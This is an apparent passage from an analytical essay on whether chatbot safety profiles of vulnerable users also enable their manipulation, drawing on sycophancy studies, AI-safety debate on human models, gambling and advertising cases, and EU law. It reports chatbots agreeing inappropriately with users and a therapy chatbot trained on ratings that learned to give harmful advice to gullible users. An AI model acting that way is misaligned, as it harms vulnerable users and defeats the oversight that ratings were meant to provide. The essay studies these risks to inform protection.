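The tone of the user's message seems to have mattered more than the profile. Without added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The messages also differed in other ways, so this comparison is less exact than the ones in the table. But the gap is almost three times the effect of the profile, and the models could respond to tone without any stored data.

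Excessive agreement can do damage similar to manipulation, even when it isn't manipulative. If someone with depression writes that their family would be better off without them, a reply shaped to fit their outlook would be harmful. The personas in this study were fictional, and their profiles were general descriptions, not safety records. A short flag that warns of suicidal thoughts might make a model more careful instead of more agreeable. But a safety layer that gives the chatbot a full description of the user could weaken the honesty it is supposed to protect.

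### What a stored profile adds

A stored profile, like OpenAI's safety summaries, adds memory across conversations. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) covers 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people, about 244 each, who also completed a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. A quarter of them scored 10 or more, the study's threshold for more severe symptoms, but only 6,639 of the conversations, about one in 28, were about mental health. A profile can carry the evidence from those conversations into the others.

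Stored labels also make it possible to search for people. A database of flags can produce a list of lonely users in seconds, and an employee, an advertiser or a thief could use it to decide whom to approach. No one can get such a list from a latent user model, because the model exists only while the chatbot is processing a particular conversation.

This advantage is smaller if the company keeps the conversations. The ChatGPT study used GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, to label conversations for loneliness, negative self-focus and other signs. The labels were used to study patterns across the group, not to classify individuals, but a company could use the same method to rebuild risk flags it had deleted, so a promise to delete them protects people much less if the chats remain. *GraphProfiler* (2026) goes further by linking clues from a person's posts into a graph of facts, from which it infers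 attributes such as age, income and home city.

The third advantage is accuracy. A chatbot given an explicit fact doesn't have to guess, which matters most when exploitable users are rare. In the hardest version of the therapy experiment, the chatbot gave harmful replies to 75% of exploitable users and 20% of others. If only 2% of users were exploitable and those rates stayed the same, only about 7% of the harmful replies would go to exploitable users. The reward for each success would then have to be more than about 13 times the penalty for each mistake for the strategy to gain more reward than it lost. Williams and colleagues expect that training would change the rates in such a population, presumably by making the chatbot more cautious. If the 2% were reliably labeled, the chatbot would make few mistakes.

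## Do protection and manipulation need the same knowledge?

If reliable labels help a chatbot exploit people, a safety layer that produces such labels might seem dangerous in itself. Written out as an argument, this worry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can give vulnerable people extra protection only if it knows who they are and what makes them vulnerable.
2. Anyone who knows this can manipulate those people more easily.
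3. A mistake, a new goal or a new owner could turn the knowledge to that use.
4. Therefore, protecting people in this way also makes it easier to manipulate them.

The sleeping-drug question supports the claim that protection requires knowledge, and it is hard to deny that this knowledge could reach other people or be used for other purposes. The argument's weak point is the word "vulnerable", which has two meanings. A doctor who calls a patient vulnerable means that the patient is likely to come to harm, and a safety layer has to know who is vulnerable in this sense. A manipulator looking for vulnerable people mainly wants those who are likely to give in. So the argument works only if the same people tend to be vulnerable in both senses, or if knowing who is in danger helps a manipulator in some other way.

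### Human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make a broader version of this argument. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They use "human model" to mean anything such a system learns about what people want or how they think. A user model is a human model of one person.

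Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space is the set of all systems someone could build, and two designs are close if a small mistake in building one could produce the other. A good psychological model lets a system predict what people will overlook and how they will react to its behaviour, and these predictions are equally useful for helping people and for manipulating them.

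One mistake they consider is reversing the sign of a system's goal, so that the system minimises what it should maximise. They would rather this happened to a system with an abstract goal, like solving puzzles, than to one whose goal draws on what people care about.

The same mistake would affect two kinds of safety layer very differently. Suppose one safety layer only flags people in danger and withholds harmful details from them. If a programmer accidentally reverses the flag, people in danger get the answers everyone got before the layer existed, and everyone else gets needless caution. The other system scored a dozen draft messages to the woman with the dog and sent the one most likely to calm her. If a programmer reversed the scores, it would send the one most likely to distress her. Both systems model their users, but a single mistake would make only the second one actively harm them.

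Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human models make a system harder to check. Suppose an AGI designs a public transport network and experts review the design. If the AGI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the experts is probably good, because the AGI had no way to aim at their approval. If it has learned what experts like, the design may only look good. They compare such an AGI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

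Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and good designs always look good. If 5% of bad designs also look good, 69% of the designs that look good are good. If the AGI knows the reviewers well enough to make half of its bad designs look good, the figure falls to 18%.

This argument seems weaker for protective user models, because a chatbot learns nothing about the company's auditors from a record that someone has depression. But when a company judges a chatbot by its users' ratings, its users are its auditors. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained got high ratings from gullible users for advice that harmed them, so those ratings were poor evidence that the advice was good.

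Some of the post's other worries don't apply to risk scores. For example, a risk score is far too crude to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation could suffer.

### Could a system avoid modelling people?

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AGI that works without human models, but they admit that it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. Even the transport network is for people, so describing the task reveals something about them. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video. A chatbot is in the second group because it learns to talk from human writing.

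Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised another objection when he debated the post with Garrabrant in 2021, which was that avoiding human models would mean giving up some human oversight. People can train a system by judging only its results, such as whether a proof is correct, or they can also judge how it reached them. Judging the reasoning could make the system considerably safer, but it also teaches the system about the people judging it, because what counts as acceptable reasoning depends partly on who is judging.

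Shah thought that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he guessed that judging a physics system's reasoning might multiply what it learns about humans by ten. Judging a sales or marketing system's reasoning would add only about 1%, because that system has to learn about people anyway. A chatbot that talks to people in crisis is much more like the sales system, so withholding oversight would do little to keep it ignorant about people.

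By then, Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what he meant by "close". His main worry was now that an overseer looking inside a system would struggle to tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them, though he still thought it possible that a system might slip from one into the other. If an inspector finds a physics system reasoning about people at all, something is wrong, but a crisis chatbot reasoning about someone's fears may be doing its job. Shah agreed that oversight is harder in such cases but was more optimistic that people could manage it.

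Shah also pointed out that a far more capable physics system, if it had goals of its own, could learn about humans quickly once it had a reason to. Keeping an AI ignorant about people is therefore a fragile safeguard. It is more fragile for a chatbot, which can form a latent user model from a few messages even if its company stores nothing.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should either model humans very well or not model them at all. That may be good advice for building an AGI, but a company building a safety layer has more options. Its user model can include how much danger someone is in and leave out what would persuade them.

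### Personalisation within limits

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) takes the worry about manipulation seriously but still argues that chatbots should learn what each person prefers. Companies usually train chatbots on the combined judgments of many people, which produces answers for an average user who may not exist.

Gârbacea grants that a model which understood someone's biases and emotional weak points could find the arguments and framings most likely to overcome their resistance. It might also slowly shift what people want towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable. The trials of tailored arguments suggest that chatbots are not nearly this precise yet, but Gârbacea is concerned about systems that know their users far better than those chatbots did.

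One of Gârbacea's replies is that giving everyone answers designed for the majority is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. This uses the word too broadly. A standard answer may suit someone badly, but it doesn't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. And even if standard answers were manipulative, that wouldn't make personalised ones safe.

A more useful reply is to limit what chatbots may personalise. In Gârbacea's scheme, a chatbot could freely adapt its tone, its level of detail and how much expertise it assumes. It would need safeguards for sensitive topics and vulnerable people. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information would have to stay the same for everyone.

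Taken literally, this scheme wouldn't let a chatbot tell other people the dangerous dose of zolpidem but withhold it from the person with depression. Gârbacea may only mean that users shouldn't be able to switch off safety rules by stating a preference, which would leave room for extra care. But the scheme doesn't specify how a chatbot should treat a fact that is safe for most people and dangerous for a few.

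The scheme may also allow too much. Tone is one of the things Gârbacea is most willing to let a chatbot adapt, but a system could draft the same true message in a dozen tones and send the one most likely to persuade the user. Limiting which parts of an answer can vary doesn't limit how the system chooses between the variations.

### Being in danger and being easy to influence

A system that only decides when to be careful needs a risk model, while a system that picks the wording most likely to persuade someone needs an uplift model, which requires different evidence.

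A company can build a risk model from ordinary records of what happened to people. An uplift model usually requires a randomised experiment, because nobody can observe what the same person would do both with and without a message. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the effect of an intervention is much harder to estimate than the risk without it, and that nobody can check the estimate using only data from before the intervention.

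Subscription companies face this difference when they try to keep customers. They usually predict who is most likely to leave and send those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argued that these may be the wrong people to approach. In one of two field experiments, a membership organisation in North America included a gift with some of its renewal messages. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the responses to build an uplift model for each company, then compared targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by how much the offer was likely to change their decision.

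Choosing which customers to contact by their likely response to the message reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by their risk of leaving, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023). In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave, perhaps because the message reminded them that they could.

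Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found something similar in a project meant to help people. It involved over 53,000 New York community college students who needed to renew their financial aid applications. Randomly chosen students received extra reminders by text and email. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

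Athey and colleagues found that if a college can remind only some of its students to apply, it does best to start with those who might go either way and leave those least likely to apply until last. Starting with the students least likely to apply without a reminder would work very poorly, though a college might naturally choose them. In one year of the experiment, reminding the best-chosen half of the students would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

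Arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.65. A student with a 5% chance of applying rises to 8%, one with a 50% chance rises to 62%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 97%. The same effect on odds therefore changes far more decisions among students who start near 50%.

This complicates the distinction between risk and uplift, because it means that a model of what someone will do anyway can be a useful first step towards a model of how much a message will affect them. When Athey and colleagues used machine learning to estimate the effect on each student directly, the results were noisy. Their models did much better when the researchers also included each student's chance of applying without a reminder.

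However, this works only if both models are about the same action. The phone company predicted who would leave and tried to stop them. A safety layer predicts self-harm, whereas someone misusing its data might want to sell loans. A lender can't calculate how a person will respond to an advertisement from their risk of self-harm alone. Distress might well make people more willing to borrow, but the lender would need separate evidence of that.

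Even for a single outcome, risk and influence are not always related in the same way. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants for very poor families in India, a job training programme, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk of a bad outcome seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but in the job training trial, risk made almost no difference. The estimates were imprecise, and the apparent benefit varied widely among people with the same level of risk. Ascarza's result is therefore not a general rule, but risk still looks like an unreliable guide to how someone will respond.

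### Why a protector might want an uplift model too

A safety team may want more than a risk model, because it can know who is in danger without knowing whom it can help. Sharma and Wilder simulated a highly accurate uplift model by letting it see some of the trial results in advance. Choosing people by their predicted benefit then always did more good overall than choosing them by risk, and usually did so even when helping people at high risk counted for extra. With realistic predictions, though, only the trial of smaller classes gave clear evidence of an advantage, because most of the trials had too little data to show who would benefit.

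A company with millions of users has much more data. Suppose its safety team wants people in distress to phone a friend. The team could test hundreds of messages, learn which ones work on whom, and perhaps save lives that a standard message would not. It would then have a model of how to influence people in distress. The model would predict phone calls rather than purchases, but some of what the team learned might be useful for selling to those people.

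The company might not need to run formal experiments. Sharma and Wilder made their data less reliable to imitate records in which nobody had assigned people at random. When benefits were predictable in the first place, choosing people by the resulting biased estimates still usually did at least as well as choosing them by risk. A company that trains a chatbot on users' reactions may also teach it what influences them, even if nobody sets out to build an uplift model.

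There are still good reasons to use only a risk model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* suggests that choosing whom to help by risk can fit people's sense of who deserves help, even when it isn't the most efficient choice. Much of a safety layer's protection also doesn't depend on influencing anyone. For example, a chatbot can withhold information about a dangerous dose even if the user would ignore any message it wrote.

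### Exploiting people with only a risk flag

A safety layer can help someone exploit its users even if it contains no uplift model. A seller can write a single offer and use the layer's flags to decide who sees it.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and 1% of them (10,000 people) are at risk. Its safety layer correctly flags 80% of the people at risk (8,000) and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (49,500). A lender has an expensive loan to sell. On average, the lender earns 50 from each at-risk person who receives the offer and loses 1 on each other recipient, because of the cost of sending offers and dealing with complaints.

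| Who receives the offer | People at risk | Other people | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | 990,000 | −490,000 |
| 57,500 users chosen at random | 575 | 56,925 | −28,175 |
| The 57,500 flagged users | 8,000 | 49,500 | 350,500 |

Everyone who received the offer saw the same words, and a person at risk was just as likely to accept it with or without a flag. The flag made exploitation profitable because the lender no longer had to send the offer to 940,500 people who weren't at risk.

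Only about 14% of the flagged users are at risk, but the lender doesn't need the flag to be accurate. With a gain of 50 and a loss of 1, the offer makes money if more than 1 in 51 recipients, or about 2%, are at risk. The chatbot should withhold the dose of zolpidem above the same probability of danger. The two thresholds are equal only because both examples use a ratio of 50 to 1, but the calculations have the same form whatever the numbers. A protector and an exploiter weigh different gains and losses, but both need the probability that a person is at risk, so they can use the same knowledge to select people.

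The lender could make money even with a flag that is almost useless for safety. If the safety layer flagged 40% of the people who weren't at risk, users would probably find it intolerable, but the lender would still earn 4,000. If it flagged 5% of them but found only one in ten of the people at risk, the lender would earn 500.

Tailoring the offer would add much less than the flag in this example. In the largest trials of political persuasion, personal data made chatbots about 5% more persuasive. If tailoring raised the lender's earnings from each person at risk by the same proportion, profit would increase by 20,000. The flag adds 350,500, because without it the lender would be better off not sending the offer.

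All of this assumes that people at risk are profitable, which the flag doesn't show. But the lender could test this cheaply by sending the offer to a few thousand flagged users and a few thousand others, then comparing the average profit from each group. It wouldn't need a model of how each person responds. Even this test would be almost unnecessary in some businesses, where the seller makes money directly from the customer's harm. A casino earns what its customers lose, so an estimate of who is likely to gamble away more than they can afford is already close to an estimate of who would be profitable.

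The company that runs the chatbot could also use the flags to keep the offer away from people at risk. If the lender could reach only users without a flag, it would lose 840,500 and have no reason to send the offer. OpenAI uses its age estimates this way when it withholds advertising from accounts it thinks belong to minors. The list of flagged users would be the same in both cases, and the company would only have to change whether the advertising system includes or excludes them.

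## Has data collected to protect people been used to sell to them?

Gambling companies face the imaginary lender's choice with real customers. They study people's behaviour to sell to them, and also to find signs of addiction so that they can stop selling to anyone who may be addicted. The best-documented case involves Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online bookmaker and casino, and a former customer whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity.

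RTM activated his Sky Betting account in April 2017 and received no direct marketing for about three months, according to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). Sky Betting then recorded a change in his preferences and began sending him offers on 28 July. It stopped sending them in late 2018 or early 2019, when it suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

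By then it had sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025). The emails offered free bets and special prizes, and he often deposited money as a direct result. He lost £46,000. No court has yet decided how much of that loss the marketing caused. Heavy gamblers receive more offers and also deposit more often, so he might have made some of those deposits without the emails.

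### What Sky Betting knew about him

RTM learned the extent of the profiling first by requesting his records and then through the lawsuit. The data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. Computer Weekly's *High Court*, a report on the first ruling, says that Sky Betting kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Sky Betting also received data from outside companies.

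The marketing team used this information to group customers and to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* gives examples. One model estimated how likely people who bet on sports before a match were to start betting during matches, so that the team could find those who might respond to encouragement. Another estimated which bingo players would try side games. A third flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

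A propensity model can be a useful step towards an uplift model, as in the study of student aid by Athey and colleagues, but the two are not quite the same. Sky Betting also monitored how customers responded to its campaigns and used the results in later ones, a process the High Court called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

Bailiwick Express' *Gambling company breached rules with parasitic email targeting* reports that the court found RTM, a Sky Betting customer, "highly available to, and responsive to, marketing", including while he was playing. A seller can find such a customer without knowing why he responds. Sky Betting's records showed that he kept coming back, and the company could act on that without a diagnosis of addiction.

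Sky Betting argued that RTM must have noticed how closely the offers matched his habits. The judge disagreed and accepted that RTM was astounded to discover the operation. This finding matters because some accounts of manipulation, such as the one by Susser and colleagues, require the influence to be hidden, and RTM could not see the process that had selected him for the emails he received.

### Did safety data feed the marketing?

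The company also had a system for protecting people like RTM. DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* describes a machine-learning project to detect customers who needed help. James Waterhouse, the head of data science, said better predictions would help steer the company's operations, customer-relations and marketing teams in their "proactive messaging and processes". So the company intended its marketing staff to act on a risk model's predictions, and they could also have used those predictions to choose whom to market to.

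Neither court found that Sky Betting had used data collected to protect RTM to market to him. The High Court found that the company's modelling had labelled him a "high-value" customer, but that it "never identified him as at high enough risk" for the company to suppress marketing to him. The Court of Appeal noted evidence that Sky Betting built its user profiles mainly from customers' transactions. On these findings, the marketing relied on commercial data and the safety system failed to stop it.

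Sky Betting's system could stop marketing to high-risk customers, but the financial thresholds for doing so were too high for a man of RTM's modest means to reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the marketing team treats anyone who loses £500 a month as valuable, and more valuable the more they lose, while the safety system stops marketing to them at £5,000. A man who earns £2,000 a month and loses all of it looks valuable to the marketing team, but he can't reach the safety threshold without borrowing. A customer who earns £50,000 a month and loses £5,000 does reach it, though that is only a tenth of their income. A fixed sum is a poor measure of risk because it ignores what the person can afford.

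Sky Betting's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be the most at risk. Computer Weekly quotes the judge's qualification that this would be visible "through the safer gambling lens and with a complete set of information". The same bets could therefore mark a customer as both attractive and at risk, depending on which team was looking and what else it knew.

This is a real business in which the seller earns money directly from the customer's harm. It also suggests that strictly separating safety data from marketing can be the wrong remedy. If Sky Betting had kept every safety record from its marketing team, RTM would have received the same emails, because the team already had the data it needed. He needed a more sensitive safety flag and a marketing system that had to act on it. Charles Ritchie of the charity Gambling with Lives similarly complained to The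 Guardian that operators use data to encourage gambling when they should use it to intervene.

The courts haven't ruled out reuse altogether, because neither decided RTM's other allegation, that Sky Betting had breached purpose limitation. After a separate investigation, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded Sky Betting in September 2024 for sharing data through advertising cookies without consent in early 2023. It found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

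Even a clear warning that a customer is at risk doesn't help if the company's marketing system doesn't act on it. Racing Post's *Free spins for self-excluded gamblers* describes how Sky Vegas, an online casino with the same owner as Sky Betting, emailed offers of free spins during Safer Gambling Week to former customers who had asked gambling companies to exclude them. In 2023, the Gambling Commission fined the bookmaker Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotion to the phones of self-excluded customers. These people had identified themselves as needing protection, so neither company needed a model to detect them.

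The Racing Post treats the Sky Vegas emails as a blunder. Using an exclusion list as a mailing list is much worse than forgetting to check it, but the people on the list receive the same offer either way.

### The High Court's ruling on consent

The deciding issue in the lawsuit was whether RTM had consented to the marketing. UK law requires companies to get consent for advertising cookies (small files that websites use to track visitors) and usually for marketing emails. Consent must be a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what the person wants, and the company has to prove that the person gave it.

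Sky Betting could point to several clicks as evidence that RTM had consented. When he activated his account, he pressed "accept and close" on a notice about cookies. In July 2017 he probably ticked a box that allowed marketing, though he didn't remember doing so. In April 2018 the company asked customers to consent again under new European rules. According to its records, RTM scrolled through the terms and the privacy notice, ticked two boxes after each, and chose to continue with his current marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the privacy notice and would have ticked the boxes to make it go away.

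In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled that this was not valid consent. She separated three strands in the idea, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2025):

- what the person actually understood and wanted
- whether the person made the decision about consent autonomously
- how well the company could prove it

The second strand is there because people often agree to things without reading them. Someone who could read a privacy notice and freely decides not to has still made a choice, so the law can hold them to it. The judge thought RTM's case was different because he clicked to get on with gambling, and his compulsion affected how he dealt with both the consent forms and the offers that followed. She concluded that he had not consented freely enough for the marketing to be lawful.

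She called it perhaps "a fine balance" and limited the ruling to his circumstances during that period. She also accepted that no consent form could remove the risk entirely, but in her view the company had to bear it. Even after the 2018 improvements, which gave customers clear information at separate decision points, someone could still tick the consent box because of their addiction.

If the ruling had stood, it would have given companies a reason to build better protective user models, because a gambling company that couldn't rely on consent from addicted customers would want to know which customers were addicted.

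### The reversal

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision on 21 April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held, and the other two judges agreed, that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Each of these depends on the dealings between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship. The company doesn't have to prove what the person was thinking, and it makes no difference whether that person was vulnerable.

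Warby's first reason was that the law defines consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes, and therefore as an outward act. He found the same approach in earlier European cases. In one, an online lottery had used a pre-ticked consent box. The European Court of Justice rejected this because leaving a box ticked is not an action, and it didn't ask what any player had wanted.

His other main reason was practical. Under the High Court's test, a company could design an excellent consent form and still break the law because of something it could not discover. During the hearing, the lawyers discussed customers who ticked a box because someone was blackmailing them or holding a gun to their head. The problem would also affect companies far beyond gambling, such as sellers of alcohol. Warby doubted that lawmakers had meant to create rules that companies could not be sure of obeying. If gambling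 regulation protected addicts too little, he thought, it was the legislature's job to fill the gap.

This argument is strong when the company can't detect a customer's condition, but weaker when it knows about it. Sky Betting itself and the Information Commissioner both proposed an exception under which consent might fail if the company knew, or should have known, that a gambling problem was impairing the customer's choice.

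Warby rejected the exception because it would bring back an inquiry into the customer's state of mind and add one into the company's. A company might also have to prove a negative, such as that a customer was not impaired. RTM's lawyers had not adopted the argument either. A risk flag on someone's account therefore has no bearing on whether that person consented to marketing.

The court also found that the High Court had treated Sky Betting unfairly, because the judge had devised the three-part analysis herself and the company had too little chance to respond to it. It also corrected her account of the technology. Sky Betting used cookie data to advertise on social media and other websites, but there was no evidence that it used cookies to personalise the emails and special offers RTM had complained about.

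### What remains of the case

The ruling leaves other ways to challenge a company that sells to people it knows to be vulnerable. The Court of Appeal suggested that ticking a consent box might not count as unambiguous consent if the customer had already told the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose. Processing someone's data might also be unfair if the company knew or should have known that the person's ability to choose was compromised. In deciding whether it was unfair, a court could consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's rules for protecting vulnerable people.

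These were side remarks and don't bind later courts. But *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, warns organisations that the remarks may have made a different line of argument possible.

That argument would matter a great deal for protective user models, because a risk flag is evidence of what the company knew. A company might respond by not looking for vulnerable customers, but the words "should have known" would make ignorance a weaker defence. Companies can sometimes process data without consent if they have a legitimate interest in doing so, but Sky Betting's lawyer had already accepted that a gambling company could not use this justification to market to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know about the problem. The High Court had made no finding that Sky Betting had such grounds.

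The Court of Appeal set aside the judgment in RTM's favour and said the case had to return to the High Court, but asked for further argument on which issues to send back. It had not decided, for example, whether his agreement in July 2017 passed the objective test. His claims that the processing was unfair and broke other data protection principles also remained, including a claim that the data revealed a gambling addiction and was therefore health information, which the law protects more strictly.

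The reversal may not be final. The UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal "in part" on 28 September 2026, according to its case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The page lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but doesn't specify which the permission covers.

### Twitter's security phone numbers

Twitter is a clearer example of reuse. In May 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of using security information to sell advertising. Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, for instance by sending login codes or helping them regain access. More than 140 million people provided these details between 2013 and 2019.

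Twitter also let advertisers upload lists of phone numbers and email addresses that they had collected or obtained from data brokers. It compared these lists with its own records and showed the ads to people who appeared in both. The FTC alleged that Twitter had included contact details users provided for security in this matching without properly telling them.

The phone numbers connected a Twitter account to whatever the advertiser already knew, but revealed nothing about anyone's weaknesses themselves. A lender with a list of people who had missed a payment could have reached them on Twitter even if they had never mentioned money there. The lender would only have had to select whom to reach, not tailor the message to them. Protective data can therefore help a seller even when it doesn't describe the person.

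Twitter had disclosed the practice in 2019 and called it an error. But the FTC had ordered the company in 2011 not to mislead people about how it protected their private information, so the alleged conduct also breached that order. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about a dollar for each person who had supplied the details. The settlement also barred it from profiting from data it had collected deceptively and required it to offer ways to secure an account without a phone number.

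### Crisis Text Line and its commercial affiliate

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, offers free support by text message to people in distress, including people thinking about suicide. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a company spun off from it. Loris sold software that helped customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity owned part of Loris and stood to receive a share of its revenue.

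Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement by saying that it had removed identifying details before sharing anything, that its terms of service disclosed the practice, and that the income would help keep a free service running. The last point deserves some weight, since a crisis line can't protect anyone if it runs out of money. Within days of the criticism, the charity ended the data sharing and said it had asked Loris to delete the data it held.

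The other two defences are weaker. Conversations are hard to anonymise, and people texting a crisis line for help are badly placed to study its terms of service. The charity's texters were worse placed than RTM, who clicked through a privacy notice on his way to placing a bet.

Loris used the charity's data to learn how to calm people down, and applied those lessons to customers who were angry about a bill or a delivery. The charity did not give Loris a list of distressed people to sell to, though, so the data helped with tailoring messages but not with selecting the people who had supplied it. Like the results of the imaginary safety team's message tests, the lessons would be useful for sales even without any names.

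### Advertising in ChatGPT

Chatbot companies hold both contact details and intimate conversations. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on the free version and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The ads were labeled and appeared below the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI said they did not influence the answers.

That last promise is important because, in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot's persuasion had a much larger effect than the position of the sponsored books. If OpenAI let advertisers influence the answers, the same user data would become far more useful to them.

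The current conversation can always affect which ads ChatGPT shows, while past chats can do so only if the user allows personalised ads. Someone who turns personalisation off can still see an ad for meal kits after asking for a recipe. OpenAI's two descriptions of ad selection are compatible because they cover these different settings. When it announced the plan in January, it described ads relevant to the user's current conversation. When the test began, it said that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads.

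OpenAI also said that it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Both rules require protective information to reach the advertising system in some form. To withhold an ad from a teenager, the system needs the age estimate, or at least an instruction based on it. To keep ads away from a conversation about depression, something has to detect the topic. RTM needed protective information to be used in this way, but it wasn't.

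The second rule may have a gap. Suppose a user describes feeling hopeless on Monday and asks about mattresses on Thursday. A ban on ads near the first conversation does not by itself stop that conversation from influencing which ad appears in the second. OpenAI's commitment not to use safety summaries for general personalisation helps, but it covers only the summaries, and the original conversation may still be among the past chats.

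OpenAI says advertisers don't receive the chats, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. Advertisers can still learn something when a person follows an ad to their website. If a company advertises only in conversations about getting out of debt, it knows roughly what each person who arrives through the ad was discussing.

All of this is stated policy, and outsiders can verify only some of it. They can see whether an ad is labeled and whether one appears beside a question about suicide. They could also create accounts with different chat histories, ask each the same question and compare the ads. A consistent difference would show that past chats affect which ads appear. Testers would find it much harder to show that a safety flag has no effect, because they can't see which flags an account carries and ads also vary with advertisers' budgets.

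### Meta's use of AI conversations

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they saw on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might later see ads for hiking boots. Users could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to opt out of this use of their conversations was not to talk to the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the UK or South Korea.

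Meta said that it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation to target ads. Privacy law already treats most of these subjects as sensitive, but they are an imperfect guide to who is easy to exploit. A person who asks the assistant how to manage on one income after a divorce has not mentioned any of them, but a lender could learn a lot from the question.

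## Which laws stop protective data from being used for persuasion?

Suppose a chatbot's safety layer flags a woman in Lyon as suicidal after a conversation. The company's advertising team then wants to use the flag to help choose which ads she sees. The product team wants the chatbot to use it to keep her talking longer, because it has found that people in distress are easy to retain.

Several laws could apply to these plans. The table shows the legal position for an adult in early December 2026, and the American rows assume that she lives in the relevant state.

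| Law | Can the company use the flag to choose ads? | Can it use the flag to prolong conversations? | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Only with explicit consent | Only with explicit consent | National data protection authorities |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not on an online platform | Yes, in most cases | European Commission or national coordinators |
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless significant harm is likely | Yes, unless significant harm is likely | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
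| EU consumer law | Yes, unless the practice is unfair | Yes, unless the practice is unfair | National consumer authorities |
| US consumer protection law | Yes, unless unfair or deceptive | Yes, unless unfair or deceptive | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | No, with one exception | Yes | Utah's Division of Consumer Protection |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Yes | Yes | Injured users, through lawsuits |

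"Yes" means only that the law in that row doesn't prevent it. In Lyon, all four EU laws could apply at once.

### Changing the purpose of the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes purpose limitation binding unless the person consents or another law allows the new use. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the company has to consider the link between the two, the setting in which it obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

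Advertising would almost certainly fail this test. The woman wrote about wanting to die, and nothing about that setting would lead her to expect the company to use her words to sell her something. The product team has a slightly better argument, since it could present longer conversations as part of the same service, or even as a way to keep her safe. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific partly so that a company can't use a phrase like "supporting our users" to justify any use of the data.

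The GDPR also bans companies from processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The ban probably covers the flag, even though it is only an inference and the woman never mentioned a diagnosis. According to CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, the EU's Court of Justice has gradually extended the ban to data from which someone could infer a sensitive characteristic with sufficient likelihood. In 2024, for example, the court held that an online order for non-prescription medicines sold only in pharmacies reveals health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. It had already held in 2023 that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, so a mistaken flag would be protected too.

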